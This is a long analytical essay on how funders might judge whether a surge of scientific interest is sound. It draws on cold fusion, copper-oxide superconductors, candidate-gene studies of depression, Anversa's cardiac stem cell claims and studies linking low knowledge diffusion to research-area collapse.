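In published and forthcoming papers, the Energy Research Advisory Board's panel found five groups that reported excess heat and 13 that did not. Whether this count favours cold fusion depends on how often good chemists mismeasure heat, and in 1989 nobody knew. Suppose that a laboratory would find excess heat half the time if the effect were real but unreliable, and one time in ten, by mistake, if it were not real. Each positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or 5, and each negative one a ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or 0.56. Multiplying the ratios for all 18 groups gives about 1.5, which slightly favours cold fusion. If mistakes happen one time in four, the product is 0.16, which counts against it. The panel had reason to suspect that mistakes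 were common. Its members saw calibrations that drifted over time, and on their visits they never saw a cell that was supposed to be producing excess heat at that moment.

Neutrons and other fusion products were a much clearer test. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they leave helium or tritium (a still heavier form of hydrogen), usually with a neutron or a proton. One watt of fusion heat requires about a trillion fusions a second. Pons and Fleischmann claimed a billion times fewer neutrons than their heat required. Some supporters suggested that the energy might pass straight into the metal without radiation, but this would not explain the missing helium and tritium. Nine of the 13 groups that found no heat also looked for fusion products and found none. Sandia National Laboratories told the Energy Research Advisory Board in June 1989 that it had run Utah-type cells for up to 45 days without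 detecting heat, tritium or neutrons. It also reported false positives in its neutron counts, which helps to explain some of the early confirmations.

Theory was a weaker guide, since both claims went against what physicists expected. The mismatch was far worse for cold fusion. Deuterium nuclei sit further apart in palladium than in deuterium gas, and the panel calculated that even a mass of that gas equal to the sun's would produce only one fusion a year. But a physicist who dismissed every unexplained result would have dismissed the superconductors too. Bauer argues in *‘Pathological Science’ is not Scientific Misconduct* that the people behind cold fusion and similar episodes worked in ways not clearly distinguishable from those of scientists who start real revolutions. If so, a funder could not have told which claim was real by watching how the researchers behaved.

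The panel admitted that it could not categorically disprove every claim. Supporters agreed that the experiment often failed for unknown reasons, so they could discount any negative result as another such failure, and a claim defended that way can survive for a long time.

### Joining in order to check

Most people who rushed into cold fusion in April 1989 were trying to find out whether it was true. A chemist who gave the claim one chance in a hundred could still sensibly spend two weeks on it, because the equipment was cheap and the effect, if real, might provide a new source of energy. Nobody could know yet whether the effect was real, so a rush was about equally likely either way, and the likelihood ratio was close to 1. A funder who saw hundreds of laboratories start work had learned that the claim was important and easy to test.

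The early departures, at least, were different. A group that built its own cells, looked for heat and neutrons, found neither and went back to its old work was acting on its own evidence, unlike the later members of an information cascade. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after such a test 80% of groups would stay if the effect were real and 20% would stay if it were not. A departure would then be a quarter as likely if the effect were real as if it were not (0.2 ÷ 0.8). Three independent departures would lower a funder's estimate of the chance that cold fusion was real from 20% to 0.4%.

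Researchers' decisions to join or leave a field become weaker evidence over time. After the Baltimore meeting, a chemist could leave cold fusion because colleagues were laughing, without finishing the experiment. By the mid-1990s, joining would have put a young researcher's career at risk, so the absence of newcomers was weak evidence about whether fusion occurred in palladium. Inferring whether a claim is true from who stays also requires a quick, cheap test. When a failure takes many years to detect, as it did in the genetics of depression, people can stay for a long time without having learned that the claim is true.

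Many physicists entered superconductivity to check the results too, and they stayed because their samples worked. The order of events also matters to a funder, since researchers crowded into superconductivity after Tokyo's confirmation and into cold fusion before there was any confirmation. But anyone who knew about Tokyo already had most of the evidence, so seeing 2,000 people at the Hilton should have added very little.

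### Ackermann's marks of a failed surge

In *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature* (2006), the librarian Eric Ackermann compared cold fusion with polywater, a supposed new form of water, to find out whether failed surges leave a recognisable pattern in the journals. Soviet chemists described polywater in 1962 after condensing water in very narrow quartz tubes, but the surge began only when an American group reported confirming it in *Science* in 1969. According to an article from the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, the American scientist Denis Rousseau showed that polywater had the same properties as his own sweat, and Boris Derjaguin, who had led the Soviet work, later analysed 25 samples and found ordinary water with material dissolved from the quartz.

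The two literatures rose and fell in a similar way. These are Ackermann's counts of all publications, lined up by their peak years:

| | Year before peak | Peak | 1 year after | 2 years after | 3 years after | 4 years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polywater (peak 1970) | 55 | 132 | 129 | 56 | 13 | 5 |
| Cold fusion (peak 1990) | 246 | 320 | 177 | 96 | 96 | 65 |

By 2001 the cold fusion count had fallen to 20.

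Ackermann took six proposed marks of a failed surge from earlier studies. Four fitted both cases: one or a few founding papers, work from several disciplines, and a rapid rise and fall in both the number of authors and the number of papers. The fifth, a preference for short reports in fast journals, fitted only the early growth. The sixth, more authors per paper, did not fit. Ackermann had doubts about the marks that fitted. He pointed out that the mark about founding papers is almost true by definition, and he had no figures for ordinary science against which to judge the mix of disciplines.

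A more serious weakness is that he compared the two failures only with the scientific literature as a whole, not with a successful surge. Superconductivity also had a founding paper and a sudden influx of authors, and its literature later shrank greatly. Two of the proposed marks, fast journals and more authors per paper, came partly from a study of early papers on pulsars, which are real stars. The marks describe surges in general fairly well. The fall in papers is the most useful of them, but a funder sees it only after spending the money.

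Ackermann's counts also show that papers can be a late signal. Cold fusion papers peaked in 1990, after the Baltimore session and the panel's report. In his breakdown by subject, which covers the journals in one large index, the rise came entirely from journals of nuclear science and technology, which went from about 28 papers in 1989 to 118 in 1990. Papers in all other subjects together fell from 151 to 121, and those in multidisciplinary journals fell from 33 to 12.

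Patterns of collaboration may be more informative. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008), in *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, mapped who had written papers together in eight fields. As a successful field grew, its clusters of authors joined into one network that contained most of them. Cold fusion, with 871 papers and 1,637 authors, never formed such a network, although research on H5N1 influenza did with only 604 papers, so size does not explain the difference. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, note that links per author rose with size in virtually every field they had studied, and that only cold fusion showed no clear rise.

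Cold fusion's sparse co-author network is what one would expect if groups came to test a claim. Each group ran its own cells, published its own answer, and had little to build with others. But this is only one failed field, and a mistaken idea with good shared tools might well produce a dense network.

### What came of them

The physicists of 1987 were right that the new superconductors were real but too hopeful about what would follow. In 2006, twenty years after the discovery, Barth and Marx reported that nobody had a convincing theory of why the materials superconduct at such high temperatures, and physicists still had not agreed on one in 2025. Publications on the copper oxides had fallen by 70–80% from their peak, while the scientific literature as a whole had roughly doubled. Publications fell even for the compounds with the highest critical temperatures. A decline that large could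 follow a real discovery if its easier questions had run out.

Applications were slow too. The copper oxides are brittle ceramics, and turning them into long, flexible tapes took manufacturers many years. *Bridging Superconductors with UN Development Goals* (2024) counts papers on what superconductors could contribute to development, and finds 3 in 1986, 44 in 1990 and 754 in 2015, so this work was still growing long after the rush had passed. Nowotny and Felt recount that older superconductors, which worked only at lower temperatures, had already inspired similar optimism in the 1960s and early 1970s, but few uses materialised and only one proved commercially viable. A funder in 1987 could have been certain that the effect existed but had little idea whether more researchers would soon explain it or make it useful.

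One of the more promising uses of these superconductors is in hot fusion. In 2021 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and its spinoff Commonwealth Fusion Systems tested a large magnet wound from copper-oxide tape. It reached 20 tesla, a field strong enough to hold hot fuel in a fairly small reactor, and the company is now building one.

A small community has kept working on cold fusion, often under the name *low-energy nuclear reactions*. In a second Energy Department review in 2004, reviewers split about evenly on whether the cells produced excess power, but most agreed that the effects were not repeatable and had not grown in more than a decade of work. Google then funded a re-examination by several universities and a national laboratory, and the team reported in *Nature* in 2019 that it had found no evidence of cold fusion. Modest public funding has since returned. ARPA-E, the US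 government's agency for high-risk energy research, revisited the earlier reviews at a workshop, in *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports* (2021), and announced $10 million for eight projects in 2023.

The most solid result so far came in August 2025 from Curtis Berlinguette's group at the University of British Columbia. Berlinguette had also led the Google-funded work. The group fired deuterium ions into palladium, which causes some ordinary fusion, and used an electric current to load the metal with more deuterium from heavy water, much as Pons and Fleischmann had done. This raised the fusion rate by about 15%. The group counted neutrons instead of looking for excess heat, and its apparatus used far more energy than the fusion released.

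## Candidate genes for depression

A chemist who doubted cold fusion could build a cell, look for neutrons and usually have an answer within weeks. Researchers had no comparably quick way to test which genes contribute to depression. Many studied *candidate genes* from the early 1990s, but it took until 2019 for a test with enough data to show that the most popular candidates were almost certainly the wrong genes.

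Twin studies suggest that genetic differences account for a little over a third of the variation in people's risk of depression. In the 1990s nobody could cheaply scan the whole genome for the genes responsible, so researchers chose a gene based on what they believed it did in the brain. They then found a place where its DNA differs between people and tested whether one version was more common in people with depression. A typical study had a few hundred participants and needed little more than their DNA and their answers to some questions.

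The most popular candidate was the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that carries the chemical messenger serotonin back into nerve cells. Common antidepressants block this protein. A stretch of DNA called *5-HTTLPR* helps control the gene. It comes in a short and a long version, and the short version leads cells to make less of the transporter. The difference in length was also fairly easy to measure. Early studies linked 5-HTTLPR to depression, but attempts to repeat them gave inconsistent results.

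### The 2003 study

Caspi, Sugden and colleagues (2003), in *Influence of life stress on depression*, suggested that the findings might be inconsistent because the short version harms only people under stress, so studies that ignore stress sometimes find an effect and sometimes miss it. Geneticists call it a *gene-by-environment interaction* when a gene changes how strongly the environment affects someone.

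The study covered 847 New Zealanders whom researchers had followed since age three. It counted the stressful events in their lives between their 21st and 26th birthdays, such as losing a job or ending a relationship. By itself, the gene made no clear difference to depression at 26. But among people with four or more stressful events, 33% of those with at least one short version of the gene had recently been depressed, compared with 17% of those with two long versions.

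Those percentages come from very few people, about 30 out of 91 in the first group and 5 out of 29 in the second. Across all participants, the interaction was statistically significant for symptoms of depression (p = 0.02) but narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05 for diagnosed depression (p = 0.056). Caspi and colleagues found a similar pattern for childhood maltreatment, and again when they asked people who knew the participants well about the participants' mood. They wrote that it was too early to speculate about clinical uses because others had not yet replicated the finding.

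Plenty of others tried, and many had already recorded depression and life events for some other purpose, so they only had to add a DNA test. Dick and colleagues (2015), in *Candidate Gene–Environment Interaction Research*, describe an "exponential increase" in studies of such interactions, by researchers from diverse backgrounds. Duncan, Pollastri and Smoller write in *Mind the Gap* that some were psychologists and social scientists adding genetics to their existing work. More than 100 publications eventually tested whether 5-HTTLPR and stress together cause depression. *The Genetics of Major Depression* reports that by 2013 a broader search for work on genetic associations with depression returned over 1,500 articles, and that researchers had tested almost 200 genes.

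### How false positives accumulate

The *power* of a study is its probability of detecting an effect that exists. Duncan and Keller (2011), in *A Critical Review of the First 10 Years of Candidate Gene-by-Environment Interaction*, collected all 103 such studies published in psychiatry between 2000 and 2009. The median study had 345 participants. If an interaction explained 0.1% of the variation in an illness, a moderate effect by the standards of modern genetics, a study of that size had less than 10% power to detect it.

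Researchers were also poor at guessing which genes to test, because nobody understood the biology of depression well enough. Duncan and Keller thought that perhaps 1% of the proposed interactions were real. Suppose, then, that researchers test 1,000 of them with 10% power, and accept a 5% chance of a false positive each time:

| | Hypotheses | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Real interactions | 10 | 1 |
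| No interaction | 990 | about 50 |

Only about one in 50 positive findings is true. Under more generous assumptions, where each hypothesis has a 5% chance of being right and studies have 55% power, 63% of positive findings are still false.

More studies of this kind did not settle the question because each one provided little evidence either way. A positive result is only twice as probable if the interaction is real as if it is not (0.10 ÷ 0.05). A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 (0.90 ÷ 0.95), so it is very weak evidence against the interaction. Twenty negative results in a row would reduce the odds that the interaction is real only to about a third of what they were. Supporters could therefore reasonably dismiss one failed replication after another.

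This assumes that each team runs one test. But *I Just Ran a Thousand Analyses* describes how researchers can define the gene's effect, the environment and the illness in several ways, and some combinations are likely to be significant by chance. A team that tries ten independent analyses of an effect that doesn't exist has a 40% chance of at least one positive result. If one of the ten tests a real interaction, with 10% power, the chance is 43%. The ratio is then about 1.1, so a reader who sees only the positive result learns almost nothing about whether the interaction is real.

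Journals and authors made matters worse by publishing selectively. Duncan and Keller found that 45 of 47 first reports of an interaction were positive, but only 10 of 37 attempts to replicate one were. Even the replications looked biased. Larger studies should detect a real effect more often, yet the successful replications had a median of 154 participants and the failures 377. Failures published without a new positive finding had a median of 1,019, which suggests that researchers needed either a very large study or something else to report in order to publish a null result.

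Research on other conditions had the same problem. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Of the 166 links that researchers had studied at least three times, only six replicated consistently. *Replication Validity of Initial Association Studies* compared significant first results with later meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones). The first result held up for only 6.3% of genetic studies of psychiatric disorders, but for 86.4% of cognitive and behavioural studies of the same disorders.

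### Meta-analyses that disagreed

Pooling small studies can make up for their low power, but only if they measured the same thing and the failures are available too. Culverhouse, Saccone and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative meta-analysis finds no evidence of a strong interaction*, list four earlier attempts to pool the evidence on 5-HTTLPR and stress:

| Lead author | Studies | People | Support for the interaction |
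|---|---|---|---|
| Munafò, 2009 | 5 | 2,999 | No |
| Risch, 2009 | 14 | 14,250 | No |
| Karg, 2011 | 56 | 40,749 | Yes |
| Sharpley, 2014 | 81 | 54,996 | Yes |

Risch's group reanalyzed the original data for 10,943 of its participants, using the definitions that Caspi and colleagues had used. NIMH's *Much Touted Depression Risk Gene May Not Add to Risk After All* reports that stressful events clearly raised the risk of depression, but the gene made no difference, with or without stress.

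Karg and Sharpley thought such analyses left out too much, and counted many more studies as replications. Karg's set included studies in which the stress was a hip fracture, or the outcome was general distress. Eleven of the studies looked only at people exposed to stress, so they had no unexposed group for comparison. At least one study that counted as support found the opposite of the 2003 result under the original statistical model.

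According to Karg, the result would stay significant unless 14 null studies were missing for every published one. Duncan and Keller replied that the missing items could be unreported analyses rather than whole studies, and a single team can run many analyses on the same data. They also noticed that close replications mostly failed while loose ones mostly succeeded, although the close ones should have done better if the original finding were true.

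The two larger meta-analyses did not end the argument either. In 2015, *5-HTTLPR and use of antidepressants after colorectal cancer* still described the field as lacking consensus after more than 80 studies.

### Two large tests

Culverhouse and colleagues tried to remove the reasons for disagreement in advance. They invited every group that had published on the question and had suitable data on at least 300 people, along with groups that had unpublished data. The participants agreed on definitions and published their plan before starting. Each group ran the same computer program on its own records. The main analyses covered 31 datasets and 38,802 people of European ancestry.

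They found no convincing interaction for any definition of stress or depression, or in any subgroup. In the analysis of childhood maltreatment and lifetime depression, each short version multiplied the extra risk from maltreatment by an estimated 1.05, with a plausible range of 0.91 to 1.21, where 1 means no interaction. The same data clearly showed that women and people under stress have a higher risk of depression, so they were good enough to reveal a strong effect. Some invited groups did not take part, which is a weakness. But some results that earlier meta-analyses had counted as support for the interaction no longer supported it once every group used the same model.

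In 2019, Border and colleagues tested the 18 genes that researchers had studied at least ten times in connection with depression between 1991 and 2016. They registered an analysis plan and used data from 621,214 people, mostly from the UK Biobank (a health study of about half a million volunteers) and an international psychiatric consortium. Individual analyses had between 62,138 and 443,264 participants.

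For sixteen of the genes, most studies had concentrated on one variant. Border and colleagues tested each variant against up to eight measures of depression and looked for interactions with childhood abuse, adult trauma and poverty, among other things, but found none. One variant, in a gene called *COMT*, had a very small effect on the severity of current symptoms, though this may be chance given how many tests they ran. Detecting an effect that small would usually take more than 100,000 people.

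Border and colleagues also compared the 18 genes as a group with all the other genes in the genome. The 18 were no more strongly associated with depression, so researchers could have done as well by choosing genes at random. *DRD2*, a gene for a dopamine receptor, was a possible exception because it stood out in the consortium's data, but it did not stand out in the UK Biobank. *The Genetics of Major Depression* lists 26 genes that had meta-analyses by 2013, and seven of them had a significant result. Five of those seven were among the 18 that Border and colleagues tested, and none of the five held up.

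### The defenders' replies

Caspi and Moffitt, who led the 2003 study, had a serious objection to large samples. A study with thousands of participants often relies on a short questionnaire about events from years ago, and people who are depressed tend to remember more bad events. Smaller studies can use careful interviews. In 2010, they and their colleagues reviewed the literature and found that nearly all the studies that failed to find the interaction had used brief questionnaires, while studies with interviews or official records mostly supported it. They also complained that Culverhouse's plan excluded small studies and counted depression at any time of life, even though it might have come before the stress.

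Culverhouse and colleagues answered the second complaint by running separate analyses where they knew the order of events, and those showed no interaction either. Adding the 2003 results to the relevant pooled analyses did not change the outcome. Border and colleagues tested the argument about measurement with simulations. Even if coin tosses had decided half of the diagnoses and half of the reports of trauma, a sample as large as theirs would almost certainly have found any effect that a study of 1,000 people had an even chance of detecting. Participants who reported childhood abuse had 1.66 times the odds of depression, so the questionnaires were measuring something real.

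A letter replying to Duncan and Keller, *Conceptual Issues in Psychiatric Gene-Environment Interaction Research*, argued that these variants may make people more sensitive to their surroundings in general, for better as well as worse. That would still produce an interaction with stress, and the large samples did not contain one. Defenders also pointed to animal experiments. Mice that lack the transporter, for instance, are more anxious. This suggests that the transporter matters, but it does not show that a common human variant changes anyone's risk of depression.

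Meta-analyses continued to find some support. *The serotonin theory of depression*, a review of reviews, lists another meta-analysis from 2018 that covered 51 studies and found a modest interaction. A later one, *Time moderates the interplay between 5-HTTLPR and stress on depression risk*, combined 22 studies and found an interaction with chronic stress but none with acute stress. An effect limited to chronic stress is plausible, and Culverhouse and colleagues had left room for a modest effect in limited circumstances, but this is a narrower claim than the one that started the surge. Border and colleagues also found no interaction between 5-HTTLPR and childhood abuse, which is often prolonged.

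### What genome-wide studies found

In a *genome-wide association study*, researchers test millions of points across the genome without guessing which genes matter. One such study of depression from 2018 had about 480,000 participants. Its strongest variant multiplied the odds of depression by only 1.044, and a study would need about 34,000 people to detect that reliably. A typical candidate-gene study had 345 people, so it could reliably detect only effects larger than common variants seem to have.

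Later studies have confirmed this. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a recent review, reports dozens to hundreds of associated locations in the genome, each with a very small effect. So the genetics of depression was somewhat tractable, but it needed a different method and far larger samples. Some researchers still study candidate genes. *HTR1A, TPH2, and 5-HTTLPR Polymorphisms*, a study of depression during hepatitis C treatment, describes the evidence on 5-HTTLPR as inconsistent. *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders* took the same approach to another set of genes, found nothing significant, and cited Border's results to support moving to genome-wide studies.

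Border and colleagues thought that the original candidates had been defensible choices given what people knew in the 1990s. The field's persistence is harder to defend. Critics estimated in 2003 that 95% of positive candidate-gene findings were false, and Risch's reanalysis followed in 2009, yet researchers were still publishing these studies at an undiminished rate in 2016. The method was cheap, and almost any group could get a positive result from it. For most of that time, the field also lacked a decisive outside check. Standard genome-wide tests do not measure 5-HTTLPR directly, so even when their results began to contradict the claims for other candidates, its supporters could say that nobody had tested theirs. Border's group had to infer which variants of 5-HTTLPR people carried from neighbouring DNA.

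Under those conditions researchers can stay in a large field for well over a decade without learning that its main claims are wrong. Publication is supposed to correct a crowd's mistakes, but here it mostly added more positive results. A funder in 2010 could see over 100 papers, many in leading journals, and psychologists arriving to join in. All of this would probably have happened whether or not the interaction was real. (Interpretability researchers would later get an outside check of their own, when some of them compared a popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, with simpler methods.)

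### Are findings on popular topics less reliable?

Popularity itself is likely to make a field's published results less reliable, for two reasons. Competition may tempt researchers to adjust an analysis until it gives a positive result. Even if everyone is careful, more teams will test each false idea. If 20 teams test the same false idea, each with a 5% false-positive rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have a positive result to publish.

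*Large-Scale Assessment of the Effect of Popularity on the Reliability of Research* (Pfeiffer and Hoffmann, 2009) looked for both effects in research on yeast, where published findings could be checked against independent results. Biologists had published thousands of small experiments on which yeast proteins interact. Other laboratories had since used automated methods to test nearly all pairs at once, whether or not anybody found them interesting. Pfeiffer and Hoffmann used software to extract more than 60,000 statements about interactions from the titles and abstracts of papers, and measured a protein's popularity by how often it appeared in the literature.

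The automated experiments confirmed about 17% of the statements, compared with less than 1% expected by chance. With each tenfold rise in the combined popularity of two proteins, the odds of confirmation fell by about 5% for an individual statement and by about 37% for an interaction that appeared in the literature at least once. The number of teams testing an idea therefore seems to matter much more than any temptation to adjust the analysis. The chance of confirmation was roughly half as high for the most popular proteins as for the least popular.

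Some of that fall may reflect real interactions that occur only under special conditions, rather than error. Biologists who study a popular protein closely will find these interactions, and the automated methods would miss them. The automated methods also make many mistakes, although these should not depend on a protein's popularity. Research on yeast proteins also differs greatly from psychiatry, where each study costs more and the outcome is much harder to measure.

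Unlike popularity, repetition was associated with greater reliability. The automated methods confirmed 8% of interactions that appeared fewer than three times in the literature, but up to 40% of those that appeared more than 50 times. A funder can therefore learn more from how often separate groups have obtained the same specific result than from the number of papers on a topic. For 5-HTTLPR, a funder would have counted only the close replications, most of which had failed.

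## Cardiac stem cells, cancer immunotherapy and large-sample studies of collapse

People who write about scientific surges usually pick ones whose endings they already know. That makes it hard to tell which features of cold fusion or the depression genes were warning signs and which are common to most surges. Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2025), in *Limited diffusion of scientific knowledge forecasts collapse*, reduced this problem by following 28,504 small areas of biomedical research, regardless of how they turned out. They asked whether areas popular only within their own circle are more likely to lose that popularity suddenly. Their introduction uses two papers as examples, one from an area of heart research that ended in scandal and one from an area of cancer research that led to a Nobel Prize.

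### Anversa and the regenerating heart

A heart attack kills heart muscle, and the body replaces very little of it. Around 2000, Piero Anversa and his collaborators claimed that stem cells from the bone marrow, or from the heart itself, could rebuild the muscle. In 2001 they reported that bone marrow cells had regenerated damaged hearts in mice. In 2002 they reported finding muscle cells with a Y chromosome in women's hearts transplanted into men. Those cells must have come from the recipients, and the team took this as evidence that the heart has a substantial supply of stem cells.

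Other researchers cited the 2002 paper nearly 500 times in about five years. Meanwhile, Anversa and his collaborators gained influence over what else was published in the area. Kang and colleagues recount that members of Anversa's group sat on the editorial boards of leading heart journals and on several panels that review NIH grants.

Outsiders soon disputed the claims. In 2004 Charles Murry's group reported in *Nature* that blood-forming stem cells did not turn into muscle in damaged hearts. In 2014 another group found that the heart's own supposed stem cells produced very little new muscle. Anversa had to leave Harvard in 2015. In October 2018, 14 years after Murry's paper, Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital called for journals to retract more than 30 papers because of falsified or fabricated data. Citations to the area fell sharply, which also hurt researchers who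 had been studying heart regeneration carefully.

### A slower start for immunotherapy

Cancer immunotherapy uses the patient's immune system against a tumour. Kang and colleagues chose a 2000 paper to represent it, by a team that included Tasuku Honjo. T cells, which can kill cancer cells, carry a protein called PD-1. The team described a second protein that restrains T cells by attaching to PD-1. Many tumours make this second protein, and a drug that stops it from attaching to PD-1 can free T cells to attack.

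By the end of 2019 this paper had 2,469 citations, but only about 290 of them (11.6%) came in its first five years. The heart paper had 887, with about 490 (55.4%) in its first five years. A funder who compared the two papers five years after each was published would have seen heart regeneration well ahead in citations. Honjo and James Allison won the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine in October 2018, the same month that Harvard called for the retractions.

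### How the diffusion index works

*Diffusion* is the extent to which a subfield's results are used by people distant from those who produced them, and in topics distant from the original ones. To measure it, Kang and colleagues gave each of more than 26 million papers two positions, in separate spaces. Each position is a list of 100 numbers that software derives from the papers.

In the *scientific space*, the software learns from the subject headings that the US National Library of Medicine assigns to papers, so papers on similar topics end up close together. In the *social space*, it learns from author lists, so papers end up close together if they share authors or if their authors share collaborators.

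The distance between two papers is

distance = 1 − cos θ

where θ is the angle between their positions, seen from the origin of the space. The distance is 0 if the two point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. A 2013 review of how to measure the renewal of heart muscle cells, for example, cites Anversa's 2001 mouse paper. Of all the subject headings that either paper has, they share only 13%. But their distance in the scientific space is about 0.16, because many of the headings they do not share tend to appear in the same sorts of papers.

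To score a subfield in a given year, Kang and colleagues take every paper from that year or the year before that cites something in the subfield. They measure the distance between each citing paper and the paper it cites in both the social and the scientific space, then average the distances in each space. Distances tend to grow as the whole literature grows, so they compare each subfield only with others of the same age in the same year. A low social score means that the people using the subfield's results are mostly its own authors and others close to them. A low scientific score means that the results are mostly used, and perhaps mostly useful, on closely related topics.

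For the heart paper, distance had almost no correlation with time since publication (0.03 in the scientific space and 0.005 in the social space). For the immunotherapy paper, the correlations were 0.48 and 0.47, so later citations tended to come from more distant topics and teams. These figures use citations up to 2019, after both outcomes were clear, so they do not show how early a funder could have told the two papers apart.

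### Counting collapses

Two papers chosen for contrast cannot show that diffusion predicts anything, so the evidence has to come from the larger sample. Kang and colleagues took their subfields from earlier research by Pierre Azoulay and others on what happens to a research area when its star scientist dies. Each subfield consists of a *seed article*, which an elite American life scientist published between 1970 and 2002, and the papers that the PubMed database lists as similar to it. Together the subfields contain nearly 1.9 million papers, which have been cited more than 80 million times.

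Kang and colleagues defined a collapse as an unusually steep loss of citations. For each subfield and year, they subtracted the citations it had received two years earlier from those it received that year. They standardised this change by subtracting the subfield's average change and dividing by the standard deviation of its changes (a measure of how much they usually vary). A change counted as a collapse if it was in the lowest 0.5% of all standardised changes (that is, at least 2.64 standard deviations below the subfield's average). Later changes also had to be below average overall, so that a single bad year would not count.

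By this definition, 4,480 subfields, or 15.7%, had collapsed by the end of 2019. That is far more than 0.5% because each subfield has decades of yearly changes, and only one of them has to qualify for the subfield to count as collapsed.

Poorly diffused subfields collapsed more often. Kang and colleagues ranked subfields by social diffusion and estimated how many would reach the age of 20 without a collapse:

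| Social diffusion | No collapse by age 20 | Collapse by age 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| Middle | 86.3% | 13.7% |
| Bottom tenth | 77.5% | 22.5% |

Size, growth and citation counts could explain some of this, so the researchers also fitted a model that adjusts for them, as well as for retractions, the deaths of elite scientists and several other factors. In this model, a fall in social diffusion from one standard deviation above the mean to one below raises the odds of a collapse the following year by 74% (plausible range 44% to 111%). The same fall in scientific diffusion raises them by about 50%.

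Despite the 74% increase, the table shows that more than three quarters of even the least diffused subfields reached the age of 20 without a collapse. If subfields never changed rank, being in the bottom tenth would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 in favour of a collapse by that age. That is real evidence, but it is too weak to justify a funder cancelling a programme.

Kang and colleagues thought social diffusion mattered more than scientific diffusion because close-knit groups share assumptions, methods and even materials, so outsiders are less likely to reproduce their findings. A good treatment for breast cancer, by contrast, is no worse for being irrelevant to heart disease. This is plausible, but the ordering depends on where one draws the boundaries of a subfield. The supplement to the 2023 preprint of the same title by Kang, Danziger and colleagues repeats the analysis with other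 boundaries. Converted into the same terms as the 74%, its results are:

| How the subfields were drawn | Social diffusion | Scientific diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed's similar articles (the main analysis) | 74% | 50% |
| Same, but each paper in one subfield only | 39% | 44% |
| Nearest papers in the scientific space | 27% | 68% |
| Nearest papers, with twice as many in each subfield | 43% | 78% |

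Low diffusion is associated with collapse in every row, so the general finding is fairly robust. The 74% figure is the highest of the four estimates for social diffusion, and social diffusion is ahead only in the main analysis.

### Stars, late arrivals and grants

Subfields in which elite scientists wrote a larger share of the papers were more likely to collapse. Calculated from the published coefficients, the chance of collapse is about 16% where they wrote 15% of the papers, roughly the average, and about 20% where they wrote 40%. Collapse was also somewhat more common where the star's collaborators held more of the subfield's NIH funding, but this link was weaker. Kang and colleagues infer that when a star's findings are popular but do not spread, other people must have tried and failed to extend them. They did not observe those attempts. Outsiders may also have stayed away because a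 famous group had the best equipment and was already running the next experiments.

Subfields that later collapsed also seemed less useful to doctors, judging by a score that estimates how likely a paper is to be cited in later clinical studies. A paper can score well without ever helping a patient.

Kang and colleagues compared scientists who published in a subfield within about two years before its collapse with those who had published there earlier. The later group produced on average three fewer papers in the five years after the collapse, and nearly five fewer in ten years. Joining at the wrong time may not explain the whole difference, because the comparison covers only subfields that collapsed. Late arrivals probably include more students who publish once and leave research, so they might also publish less than the earlier group in a healthy subfield.

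After attention to these subfields collapsed, about 83% of them had papers acknowledging new grants, with a median of six grants. The number of new grants per year had peaked about seven years before the collapse and was already falling by then. If the earlier trend had continued, new grants would have stopped within about three years, but they declined much more slowly.

Kang and colleagues interpret this as funding lagging behind scientific opinion. The evidence for a lag is not very strong, because their projection extends a curve fitted to the years before the collapse, and funding rarely falls to zero. When each paper is assigned to only one subfield, the share with new grants drops to 68% and the median to two. The earlier peak also fits poorly with the idea that funders are the last to notice, since on average they had been making fewer new grants for years before citations collapsed.

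### Losing attention without being wrong

A collapse in this study is a loss of citations, which can happen for many reasons, such as researchers answering the question or finding a better method. Publications on copper-oxide superconductors fell steeply although the effect was real. Research on depression and the serotonin transporter gene continued although its central claim was almost certainly wrong.

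Anversa's heart papers are an example of a collapse involving fraud, but the model suggests that fraud is probably not the usual cause. Once the other factors are included, a retraction in a subfield has no clear association with collapse. The estimate is close to zero, though imprecise because retractions are rare.

Half of the subfields in the sample have no more than about 100 papers, accumulated over decades, so they are closer to single research questions than to something as large as oncogene research. Each grew out of a paper that an elite American scientist published in 2002 or earlier. The sample leaves out areas founded by obscure people. It also leaves out everything outside biomedicine, which is a good reason for caution about using the index on alignment grants.

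Low diffusion can also have innocent causes. A paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Decline in the Transmission of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports that new ideas have spread much less beyond their original fields over the past four decades, and links the decline to technical language. Comparing subfields within the same year removes the general trend, but a subfield with unusually difficult vocabulary could still score badly even if its results were sound. A new subfield may also need to be small and close-knit. Kang and colleagues accept that dense networks may be crucial for starting risky projects, and they do not want the index to replace judgements of research quality.

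High diffusion is no guarantee either. The claim about stress and the serotonin transporter gene drew researchers from several fields, so it would probably have scored well on diffusion, but few of them could have noticed that the original studies were too small.

### Do independent teams get more reliable results?

Citations show who uses a result but not whether it holds up. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, checked published results directly, much as Pfeiffer and Hoffmann had done with yeast proteins. They compared 51,292 published claims that a particular drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular human gene with results from a programme that used robots to test thousands of compounds on human cells, regardless of what anyone had published. They counted a claim as replicated if the robotic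 tests showed a change in the same direction.

The published claims had the right direction 55.6% of the time, little better than the roughly 50% expected from guessing. But many drug effects depend on the type of cell or the dose, so Danchev and colleagues concentrated on effects that were consistent across the robots' different conditions. Among these, claims with little support, nearly all from a single paper, replicated 19% more often than chance. Claims with the strongest support, from about seven papers on average, replicated 45.5% more often than chance.

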